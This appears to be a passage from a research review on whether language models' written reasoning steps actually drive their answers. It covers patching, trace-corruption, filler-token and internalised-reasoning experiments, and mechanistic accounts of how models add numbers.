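Suppose the model works out B early and carries it forward to the answer. Replacing the first problem's activations with the second's at all five tokens between B's equation and the start of the answer should then transfer B=4. The model would add 4 to the 1 from the first problem and answer 5, which is correct for neither problem. This happened in 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When Shalev Merin instead replaced the activations at the digit where the two equations for B differ, the model gave the predicted answer in 88–90% of pairs.

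So the model did not carry a separate sub-answer past its equation, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. It may still have begun to form the final answer at the equals sign just before it. In pairs with different answers, replacing the same five tokens produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly through that equals sign.

All of this concerns the information the model has before it writes. The patching results inside the chain are the stronger evidence for claims (2) and (3). They don't depend on probes, and one of the control experiments supports them. In 81% of pairs with the shortened chain, replacing the part of the activations that represents B at the written digit changed the value of A that the model wrote four tokens later. However, the re-test covered only one of the nine models.

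### How a step finds the previous state

Patching shows that a written value matters to the next step, but not how the network finds it. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, investigated this in networks with only two layers, which they trained from scratch on procedures of the form

s<sub>t</sub> = F(s<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the next item of the input, s<sub>t</sub> is the state after step t, and F is the step rule. One of the tasks is parity. The state starts at 0, and the rule gives 0 if the state and the next item are equal and 1 if they differ. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, the model should write the states 1, 1, 0, 1. The final state is 1 because the list has an odd number of 1s.

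To write the third state, the network needs the third item and the second state. It can get them as follows:

1. Attention in the first layer looks back to the marker at the end of the list. The distance from there to the current token gives the number of the step.
2. Attention in the second layer uses that number to find the matching item, in this case the third.
3. The second state needs no search, because it is the last token that the model wrote and the forward pass starts from it.
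4. The second layer's MLP combines the item and the state into the next state.

Cabannes and colleagues call the arrangement that fetches the item and the state an *iteration head*. They first worked it out in theory and then found it in trained networks, where the attention patterns were almost identical whatever digits the list contained. When they forced the network to use only the ideal attention patterns, it still got everything right. When they blocked attention to the marker or to the matching item, accuracy fell almost to chance.

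Fetching the values was largely separate from applying the rule. The researchers trained a network to copy lists, then retrained only its second MLP on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy after fewer than 20 passes through the new data. In such a network, one mechanism supplies the inputs at every step and the same rule acts on them, much as the stated procedure describes.

A correct trace doesn't guarantee this mechanism. Some networks with less room in their activations learned to look only at every second position. A single-layer network, which cannot hold the two-layer arrangement, also learned to write correct parity traces. A network can also solve parity easily by adding up the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. In some settings, networks that did this without a trace beat those that wrote one.

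Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, tested for such shortcuts in larger networks modeled on GPT-2. Their tasks have 60 possible states, and the model writes the new state after each input item. They trained the model on sequences that used only some of the possible input items, then tested it on sequences that mixed all of them. A shortcut that used the inputs alone should have failed on the unfamiliar mixtures, but the model made no errors on them. They concluded that it was also reading the states in its scratchpad.

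They then put wrong states into the scratchpad. Errors anywhere before the latest state hardly affected the next state. When the latest state was wrong, the model gave the correct next state only 1.7% of the time.

In these tasks, applying the rule to a wrong state always produces a wrong next state, so if claim (3) holds, the model should score close to zero. But a model that guessed among the 60 states would score only 1.7%, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the model applied the rule to the wrong state. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence in the activations, where groups of neurons in the last layers respond to particular combinations of input item and previous state. Each group covers the combinations that lead to one new state under the step rule.

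This dependence on the latest state comes from training, and further training can weaken it. After training on traces where that state was wrong, the model gave the correct next state 89.6% of the time. It had apparently learned to recover the true state from its activations at earlier tokens.

Large pretrained models may also reach an answer in several ways at once. Pan and colleagues describe work by Dutta and colleagues, who found that a model can work toward an answer directly from the question while it follows the written steps, and that the two processes merge in later layers. The answer would then depend only partly on the written steps.

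### Replacing the trace

The most direct test of claims (2) and (3) is to change the text and let the model continue. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports such experiments on multi-digit multiplication and on dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the stored results of smaller problems. In these experiments, changing an intermediate value in the text could change the final output, much as changing a variable alters what a program returns.

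A single change of this kind leaves several explanations open. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes comparing a model's direct answer with its answers after four kinds of trace. Boman has not yet published results from this test, but the sum 29+57 shows what it could reveal:

| Trace placed before the answer | Answer if the model continues from the trace | Answer if the model works from the question |
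|---|---|---|
| The model's own, if correct | 86 | 86 |
| A correct trace from another source | 86 | 86 |
| The correct trace up to the first step, with the carry changed from 1 to 0 | 76 | 86 |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | No usable state | 86 |

In the third row, an answer of 76 would be stronger evidence than another wrong answer, because applying the step rule to the altered carry gives 76. The other rows help to explain where a benefit comes from. If a correct trace from elsewhere helps more than the model's own, then mistakes in writing the steps are limiting the model's performance. If irrelevant text helps as much as a correct trace, the benefit probably comes from the extra forward passes rather than the stored values.

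The place of the change matters too, because a model could simply copy its answer from the last line of the trace.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured how much such copying can distort results. On 300 school-level math problems, adding errors to the last third of a worked solution cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Most of these solutions ended with a sentence stating the answer. When Garcia removed that sentence and kept the reasoning, similar errors cut accuracy by only 4 points, which suggests that the 76-point drop mostly reflected where the answer was written.

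The opposite happened with 60 synthetic problems whose solutions don't restate the answer at the end. Errors in the first third of the solution, which sets out the quantities that later steps use, reduced accuracy by 77 points. Garcia recommends noting where a trace states its answer, introducing errors at every position in turn, and checking how well the model does with the question alone. By the last check, 29+57 would be a poor test for a current model because it can get 86 without any trace.

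A model may recover from an error in its written steps for more than one reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test that changes one step, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue from there. The model may carry the error through to a wrong answer, correct it openly, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. The paper counts both kinds of recovery as evidence that the written steps did not determine the output. But a model that openly corrects an error must have read it, so open correction is weak evidence that the model ignores its written steps.

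Such recoveries are common. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that arithmetic errors in intermediate steps lowered accuracy by 18% on average across the models it tested, with the largest drops in smaller models. In one of its examples, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, carried a wrong value through to a wrong answer without flagging it.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a test close to the full comparison, but with free-form reasoning instead of a prescribed trace. Their models act as agents, issuing commands to move some files without touching any that are locked. Occasionally, a message announces that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent has to work this out from the starting state and every change since, much as in the parity task.

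Reasoning before each command made both models much less likely to try to move or delete locked files. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one, compared with 1.4–2.3% with reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% and 3.4–4.8%.

The researchers then took 400 decisions for each model and varied the text before the command. They used the model's own reasoning, a row of dots of the same length, reasoning from a different episode, an accurate table of every file's location and lock, or nothing. Only the model's own reasoning gave the full benefit. Since the dots didn't, the result suggests that the content mattered as well as the extra forward passes. The table's result is harder to explain, because the table contained exactly the state the agent needed. Perhaps these models act more readily on a state they have derived themselves,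 but the experiment doesn't settle this.

In another test, similar to changing the carry in a sum, Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history that differed from its own in the state of one lock. The agent acted on that reasoning, although the correct history was still in its prompt. This is good evidence for claim (2), at least for these two fairly small models.

Reasoning that controls the action can still contain mistakes. In 75 cases, the agent's earlier notes correctly listed a file as unlocked, and the agent then received a message about a change that locked it. Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 cases without new reasoning and in 21 with it. In all 21, the file's lock had also changed earlier, and the model wrongly concluded in its new reasoning that the file was unlocked. In a repeat of the test, numbering the messages and explaining that each was a separate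 event cut these errors from 26 to 13.

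## Can wrong or meaningless steps give right answers?

Changing a written step often changes the answer, which suggests that models use their steps. Other experiments suggest the opposite, because models reach right answers after steps that are wrong, irrelevant or missing. How much these results prove depends largely on whether the model needed the steps to answer.

### Correct outputs after faulty traces

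The first such mismatch appeared in Nye and colleagues' work on tracing Python programs. Nye and colleagues scored each output and each trace separately. An output was correct if the trace's last line gave the right value for the program's result. A trace was correct only if it listed the same lines of code as a real run, in the same order, with the right value for every variable after each line. The figures below count single runs of a program. (The lower accuracies given earlier for the same models required all three test runs of a task to be right.)

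| Training data | Correct output | Fully correct trace | Share of correct outputs with a faulty trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 374 programming tasks | 24.6% | 6.7% | 73% |
| About 17,000 more programs | 35.5% | 26.8% | 25% |
| Further traces and single lines of code | 46.0% | 41.9% | 9% |

A fully correct trace contains the correct output, so the last column can be calculated from the other two. With the least training data, nearly three quarters of the correct outputs came after a trace with at least one error. Claim (1), that the written steps are correct, is false for those runs.

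Claim (2), that the answer depends on the steps, is harder to judge. A model trained on the same 374 tasks to answer directly got 22.0% of the outputs right, so the tracing model may have found many of its outputs without using the trace. But the scoring was also strict. One wrong value for a variable that never affects the program's result makes the whole trace count as wrong, even though the model can still reach the right output by following the other lines.

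More training data improved the traces much faster than the outputs. The new data included about nine million examples of a single line of code with the variables before and after it, which gave the model practice in applying the step rule. Direct answering got worse with the 17,000 extra programs, so the tracing model's gains probably didn't come from better guessing. Right outputs with wrong traces seem to be mostly a sign of poorly learned steps. Zhou and colleagues found no such cases among Codex's correct answers to addition problems.

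### Search steps from another maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the steps have to concern the right problem at all. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30×30 grid, and the traces recorded a standard search algorithm called A*. A* keeps an "open" list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open cell *n* with the lowest value of

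f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

g(n) is the number of moves from the start, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A start at (1,3) with a goal at (2,5) has g=0 and h=1+2=3. A* then closes that cell, adds its free neighbors to the open list and repeats until it closes the goal. The trace records every cell that A* opens or closes, so anyone can work out the path from it.

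The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a trace and a path. They trained one network on mazes without loops and another on grids with randomly placed walls. A program replayed every trace the models wrote and checked each step against the rules of A*. A path counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it wasn't the shortest.

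On its own kind of maze, the loop-free model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid trace. For the random-wall model the figures were 56.2% and 81.1%, so almost a fifth of its correct paths followed a faulty trace. In a separate test with less training data, the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones. In 8.2% of the loop-free model's responses across all the test mazes, the search followed the rules but the model gave a different path from the one it found. The model either didn't use the trace for its answer or misread it.

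Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training traces, so that every maze came with its own correct path but with the search steps for some other maze. They tested all the models on five kinds of maze:

| Training mazes | Training steps | Loop-free, as in training | Loop-free, many short dead ends | Loop-free, long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
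| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped steps never wrote a valid trace, but they still did about as well as the models trained on correct steps, and often much better on unfamiliar mazes. The random-wall results held up when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights, and again with a different shuffle.

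For the swapped models, claims (1) and (2) fail. Their traces describe a search of some other maze, so the models must find the path from the question. The extra forward passes may help them do this, or training on search steps may teach them something about mazes in general. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%.

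This result undermines the common argument that a model must be carrying out a procedure if training on the procedure's steps makes it more accurate. It is weaker evidence about the models trained on correct steps, which are different networks and may well use the steps they write. Nobody changed a step in one of those models' traces to see whether the path changed.

The paper's own test on a pretrained model suggests the opposite. The researchers further trained Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes, with the search steps written as English sentences. On mazes with long corridors, the model trained on correct steps solved 99.3%, all with valid traces. The model trained on paths alone solved 78.2%, and the one trained on swapped steps solved 76.6%. Training on swapped steps led to worse results than training on no steps for four of the five kinds of maze, though sometimes only slightly. Valmeekam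 and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their main finding, because the model trained on swapped steps still did much better than the model before training. But the model trained on paths alone is the better comparison, and the swapped steps gave almost no benefit over it.

### Dots in place of steps

If the content of the steps doesn't matter, a model should be able to use any text of the same length. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the steps with a row of dots, which they call *filler tokens*. In their main task, 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list A=05, B=75, C=22 and D=13, the answer is yes, because B, C and D add up to 10 in both positions.

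The written solution adds each pair and looks for a third string that completes the sum. C and D add up to 35, and B completes the sum. Adding one pair doesn't require the result of another, so a network can add all the pairs at the same time, one at each dot.

A network with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch, solved problems on lists of 12 strings with 100% accuracy when it wrote dots before its answer. Without the dots it reached 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data. To check that the network did useful computation at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with 60% of the dots.

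So extra forward passes can improve accuracy even when the text is meaningless, and a gain from writing steps is not enough to establish claim (2). But the network learned to use dots only under narrow conditions. It succeeded when half its training examples had the pair sums written out. When it trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried written solutions in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as when a person carries a 1 in long addition. In eight of nine training runs, the network didn't learn to use the dots from these examples.

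Dots are also limited in theory, because they add room for parallel work but do not let one result feed into the next through the text. Even with a very large number of dots, a standard model can solve only problems that split into parallel calculations with a fixed number of stages. Written steps can take it further because each new token can depend on the one before. Pfau and colleagues noted that the commercial models of 2023, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens on common tests. In Mouseli and Moayedi's more recent experiment with small models, dots also did worse than the model's own reasoning.

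### Removing the steps during training

Replacing the steps with dots keeps the extra tokens but removes their content. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) removed the tokens as well. They first trained a model to write out its multiplication steps, then deleted those steps from the training examples a few tokens at a time, starting from the left. For 12×34, the full chain contains 48 and 360, which the model adds to get 408. By the end of training, the examples contain only the question and the answer.

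GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. At the start of training, its written chains were about 246 tokens long. When trained only on questions and answers, it got none of these problems right and 29% of four-digit ones.

Retraining may have erased the advantage of Nye and colleagues' scratchpad models because it removed all the steps at once. Deng and colleagues found that the speed of removal matters. For seven-digit numbers, deleting 8 tokens per pass through the data worked, but deleting 16 made training fail. Even at the slower pace, one of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers failed.

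The method also did not work equally well everywhere. GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the steps for eleven-digit numbers. On the GSM8K word problems, a version of the larger Mistral 7B kept only part of the benefit of writing out the steps. It solved 68% of the problems with written steps, 51% after the steps were gradually removed, and 38% with ordinary direct training.

A model trained like this no longer writes steps, so the four claims don't apply to it directly. But it shows how claim (1) could hold without claim (2). If such a model could still write its steps, it could produce a perfect trace for a nine-digit product it had already computed internally.

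The procedure may also change as it moves inside. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network that had learned four-digit multiplication by Deng and colleagues' method. It got every product right, while ordinary training gave less than 1%, even in a 12-layer network. If a<sub>0</sub> and b<sub>0</sub> are the last digits of the two numbers, a<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>1</sub> the digits before them, and so on, then each digit of the product comes from a column total:

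t<sub>k</sub> = (sum of all a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> with i+j=k) + the carry from column k−1

For 12×34, the column totals are 2×4=8, then 2×3+1×4=10, then 1×3+1=4 with the carried 1, which gives 408. The network's first layer fetches pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier token positions. Its second layer collects the pairs needed for the next digit, and a probe could read the column totals from the network's activations fairly accurately. The network learned from the written steps but did not follow their order, which was to multiply the whole of one number by each digit of the other and keep a running sum.

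Bai and colleagues also trained a network without written steps, using an extra signal that made it predict the column totals internally, and it too learned to multiply. For this task, at least, the steps mattered as a guide during training, and the network could then multiply without them.

### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Other methods keep the intermediate steps but move them out of the text. The model feeds some of its activations back in as input, as a short series of "thought" vectors that people can't read directly. *SIM-CoT* (2025) distinguishes several ways to train such models. Coconut trains the vectors only through the final answer, CODI trains a model to match the activations of a version that writes its steps, and SIM-CoT adds a training signal for each step.

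Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, asked whether a model trained with CODI really goes through the steps it learned from. They used a task from Cabannes and colleagues' work, in which the state starts as the first number on a list and each later number x<sub>t</sub> updates it:

s<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t−1</sub> × x<sub>t</sub> + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

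With two updates, a three-layer network formed the middle state, which the researchers could read from the hidden vectors. When they blocked the answer position from accessing those vectors and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The last number on the list reached the answer position directly by a separate route, and the network combined it there with the middle state. With three updates, both middle states appeared.

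With four or more updates, only the last one or two states were readable. The network could skip the others because many updates destroy information. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders after division by 50, so each remainder could have come from ten different states. By Liang and Pan's formula, about 59% of the possible multipliers lose information this way. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few numbers.

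When the researchers divided by a prime number such as 41 instead, no update lost information. Accuracy dropped sharply and the readable states disappeared. In a second task without modular arithmetic, the shortcut was again available only when updates merged different states.

These networks were small and trained for a single task, but the experiment is a good test of an internal version of claim (3), that each state comes from the previous one by the step rule. The claim held for two or three updates and appeared to fail for more, although the network had trained on the complete procedure. The experiment also shows that a model has less opportunity to skip steps when every step preserves information about all the earlier ones, as in parity.

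### Right answers after the chain fails

A written chain can also end in a wrong answer even when the model could have found the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested this with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They gave the model each problem twice, asking once for steps and once for only the final number. Then they copied the activations at one token of the written chain into the last token of the second prompt and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers, which can take thousands of attempts per problem.

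LLaMA got 84.6% of the problems right with steps and 8.7% without. With the copied activations, LLaMA gave the right answer in at least one attempt for 99.5% of the problems, and Qwen did so for 99.7%. All but six of LLaMA's failed chains had at least one successful attempt.

These figures overstate how available the solution was, because one success in thousands of attempts is enough. When LLaMA's original chain had failed, the median share of successful attempts was 8.1%. Some of those successes were due to chance. In a control on 100 problems, the researchers repeated successful attempts but replaced the copied activations with random ones of the same magnitude, and the model still found the right answer in 20.7% of cases.

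The model also often wrote out a new solution, although the prompt had told it not to show steps. In one problem, a 300-gram bag of chips holds five servings of 250 calories each, and the question is how many grams a person with 200 calories left can eat. LLaMA's first chain multiplied 0.8 servings by the weight of the whole bag and got 240 grams. After the researchers copied in the activations from the word "each", the model wrote out a new solution, divided the bag's weight by five and got 48 grams.

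When LLaMA wrote a full solution, 62.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a number. Activations from the first quarter of the chain also worked better than those from the last, which would be unexpected if they contained a finished answer. In many cases, the activations may have only prompted the model to try again with a useful start. A fairer baseline would be the number of problems the model solves with the same number of ordinary retries.

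The study does not refute claim (2), because the wrong answers followed wrong steps. But it shows that a wrong chain is poor evidence that the model lacked what it needed to solve the problem.

### When the model needs the steps

Much of the evidence that models don't use their written steps comes from tasks they can learn to do without writing any. That evidence can't show that models don't use the steps on tasks that require them. For example, GPT-2 Small could learn to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing the steps but still had to write some of them for eleven-digit numbers, so its success on nine digits doesn't show whether it uses the steps it writes for eleven.

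Parity is the clearest case in which a model needs meaningful steps, at least in theory. A model that writes the running state after each item needs a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that a model writing only dots would need a number of tokens that grows faster than any fixed power of that length. The proof covers a simplified model in which each attention unit reads from one position at a time. Real networks can read from many positions at once, and some that Cabannes and colleagues trained solved parity by counting. In the 2025 paper's training experiment, however, dots didn't help a real network learn parity on longer lists.

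If a model succeeds with steps but fails both without them and with dots in their place, its answer very probably depends on what it wrote. That supports claim (2), but not necessarily claims (1) or (3). *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written tokens can carry the state of a computation from one forward pass to the next even if, read as English, they don't accurately explain that computation. In principle, a model could use the words in a trace to store something other than what they mean to a reader.

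A model trained on a prescribed trace is unlikely to reach right answers through wrong steps, because the training rewards it for writing the correct carry where a carry belongs. Training that rewards only the final answer makes this much more likely. Valmeekam and colleagues used such training on their random-wall model, which had already learned from correct search steps. Its accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The decline is not inevitable, since about 98% of the loop-free model's correct paths still had valid traces after the same training.

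## What computes each single step?

Even when a trace is correct and the answer depends on every line of it, each line comes from forward passes whose computation the model never writes down. To write "8+7+1=16, write 6, carry 1", the model has to find the two digits and the carry in the earlier text, add them, determine whether to carry, and write out whatever the next step will need. Claim (4) is that this hidden work also follows the description.

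Most of the evidence comes from models that add two numbers in one forward pass, without a scratchpad. A step of long addition is a small sum of the same kind, so the findings are relevant. But the step also has to add a carry, and few of the experiments include this third number.

### Finding and copying the digits

The *attention heads* that make up each attention layer find and copy digits. This is because, as *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) points out, only attention heads can move information between tokens.

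Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced how GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter open model, finds the numbers in a sum. Twenty of its 448 attention heads had about 84% of the effect of all 448 combined. Eleven of those twenty bring the two numbers to the last token of the question, where the model adds them. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found that networks trained on addition have different heads for adding a pair of digits and for using the carry from the previous column.

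The evidence on copying is mostly theoretical. *Position Coupling* (2024) constructs by hand an attention head that copies the right digit from one of the numbers. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) proves that a single layer with four heads can add several long numbers if it has a scratchpad and position labels that link matching digits. These results show what a network could do, but not whether trained models do it. The best evidence from trained language models is Kudo and colleagues' patching experiment, in which the model took a value from the latest line that stated it.

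### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark also asked what the model does with the two numbers once it has them. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. In all three, the activations for a number *a* roughly fit this formula:

helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) is a list of nine values. One is *a* itself, and the others are cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a table of fitted weights that turns these nine values into the model's much longer list of activations.

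Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle. The circle's *period*, T, is how far one counts before returning to the same point. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a point, so the position on the circle gives the last digit. The value *a* grows steadily as the point goes round, which stretches the circle into a helix, like a spring.

Numbers on a circle can be added by rotation, as on a clock face, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The number *a* sits at an angle of 360° × a/T, so adding the angles of two numbers gives the position of their sum. For 8+7, this works as follows:

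| Period | Angle of 8 | Angle of 7 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 360°, the same as 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 252° | 540°, the same as 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 28.8° | 25.2° | 54° | It is 15 |

The largest circle gives the whole answer, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could change 15 to 14 or 16. The smaller circles have wider angles between neighboring numbers, so they can rule out such errors. In principle, a carried 1 would move the position on the period-10 circle by another 36°, from 5 to 6, but Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only sums of two numbers.

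"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J adds numbers by representing them as points on a helix. The test runs the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaces the activations at that number with the ones the paper's helix formula gives for the original number. This pushes the model toward the original answer almost as strongly as the original activations do (7.2 against 8.3 on the paper's scale). The paper concludes that MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum and layers 19 to 27 turn it into the output token.

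They could not isolate how the layers compute the sum's helix from the helices of the two numbers. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, where x and y are the two angles. The sum's helix also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well.

### Several small sums in parallel

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire have since found some of the neurons that do the adding in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied sums of numbers from 1 to 100 and questions about months, weekdays and hours. They identified 28 neurons in one MLP layer, about 0.2% of that layer, which form separate groups for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group works out the sum's remainder after division by its own period. To find the time four hours after 18:00, the model adds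 18 and 4 in parallel:

| Period | Remainders of 18 and 4 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 and 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 and 4 | 2 |

These remainders fit 22, but also 2 and 42, so the model needs some information about size to choose between them.

When the researchers switched off the 28 neurons, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off every other neuron in the layer instead, it fell only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. The researchers may therefore have missed some neurons with long periods. Two of the 28 neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighboring answers, such as 21 or 23 in place of 22.

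The way a model represents something can suggest the wrong algorithm. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle, which suggests that it would move halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to write 14.

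The researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers by moving points on them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the explanation compelling but incomplete for this reason.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether making Llama's internal circles neater would improve its accuracy. On month questions with sums of up to 96, the original model got 36.3% right. Training it only to bring those circles closer to the ideal shape, without scoring its answers, raised this to 73.3%. But when the researchers copied just the neater circles into the original model, accuracy barely rose, to 37.3%. The training must also have changed something outside the circles that the higher accuracy depends on.

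Models with circles may not all use them in the same way, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that similar representations of numbers can function in fundamentally different ways in different models. In models trained on addition from scratch, the way numbers are split into tokens determines whether the circles appear.

### Separate digits and a missing carry

Schoolbook addition treats the units, tens and hundreds separately, and *Modular Arithmetic* found evidence of a similar division in how models add three-digit numbers. The main experiments tested Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on sums without carries. In one example, the model is given 347+231, which equals 578, and the researchers replace the activations of its "units circuit" with those from 261+512=773. The model then answers 573, so only the units digit changes.

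The swap often failed, though. In Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it did so in 24%, 15% and 33.5% of cases. The circuits also contain about 60% of the MLP neurons in the layers concerned, so they divide the network much more coarsely than Goodfire's 28 neurons do.

The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A circle with period 10 records the units digit, and *Modular Arithmetic* found a neuron in the units circuit that responds to even results. But nobody has fully matched the circles to the digit circuits, and the experiments used different ranges of numbers.

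The carry is harder to locate. *Modular Arithmetic* also swapped in the units circuit from 347+415, where 7+5=12 produces a carry. If that circuit passed on the carry, the answer to 347+231 should change from 578 to 582. Instead, the model mostly shifted toward 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, so the carry is probably worked out somewhere else.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of looking inside models, includes a direct search for the carry. For example, 17+25=42 has a carry and 30+47=77 doesn't. If part of the activations represents the carry and nothing else, then replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The researchers tried five methods of finding such a part, on sums of numbers with up to two digits.

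In Gemma-2 2B, the results were no better than chance. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best method gave the expected answer 65% of the time. The same method scored between 84% and 100% when used to look for a variable that records which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no separate carry variable, or may represent it in a form the methods cannot detect.

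*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that probes could read the carries in three-digit sums with almost perfect accuracy by layer 19. But the probes may only be detecting the digits that cause the carry.

Dalton found the same mismatch in Olmo-3-7B as it wrote out column addition, which is closer to a scratchpad step. Probes could read the carry, but Dalton could not reliably change it. The test used 64 pairs of problems in which changing the carry should alter just one digit. Ordinary activation patching never produced the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced it in 1.6% of cases for the earliest version of the model and 12.5% for the final one.

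The written carry may be part of the explanation. Dalton blocked the final version of the model from reading the passage where it had applied a carry, and this disrupted the digit in that column little more than blocking a random passage did. Also blocking the previous passage, where the model had worked out the carry, caused significantly more disruption than blocking a random pair. The model seems able to recover the carry from either passage. But the blocking also affected other digits, so the carry cannot account for the whole effect.

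In small addition models, *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found that "decision heads" judge whether a column needs a carried 1 and the last MLP adds it. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a network with 4.8 million parameters to multiply four-digit numbers directly. Its best accuracy was 1% with the digits run together and 89% with a space between them.

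In the successful network, the space before each digit of the answer holds the incoming carry as a position on a ring. Carries in multiplication can be larger than 1, and here they went up to 30. For one of the middle digits, replacing the activations at that space changed the digit by exactly the difference between the original carry and its replacement in 95–100% of cases. The test could not establish whether the space held the carry alone or the column's total with the carry included. In either case, the researchers found a place where they could change the result of carrying, which the searches in larger models have not found.

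### Is it still the same algorithm?

These mechanisms may still carry out long addition, even though they don't look much like a description of it. An algorithm specifies the states and the rule that leads from one to the next, but not how a machine carries out the rule. The same program can run on chips that add in different ways. By this standard, a model that reads 8, 7 and a carried 1, then writes 6 and carries 1, is running long addition whether it uses circles, digit circuits or a memorized table.

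Mueller and colleagues use a precise version of this idea, called *causal abstraction*, in their benchmark. A simple description of a network is faithful if changing a value in the description has the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. A scratchpad makes this easier to test, because researchers can change the written carry even when they cannot find a carry in the activations.

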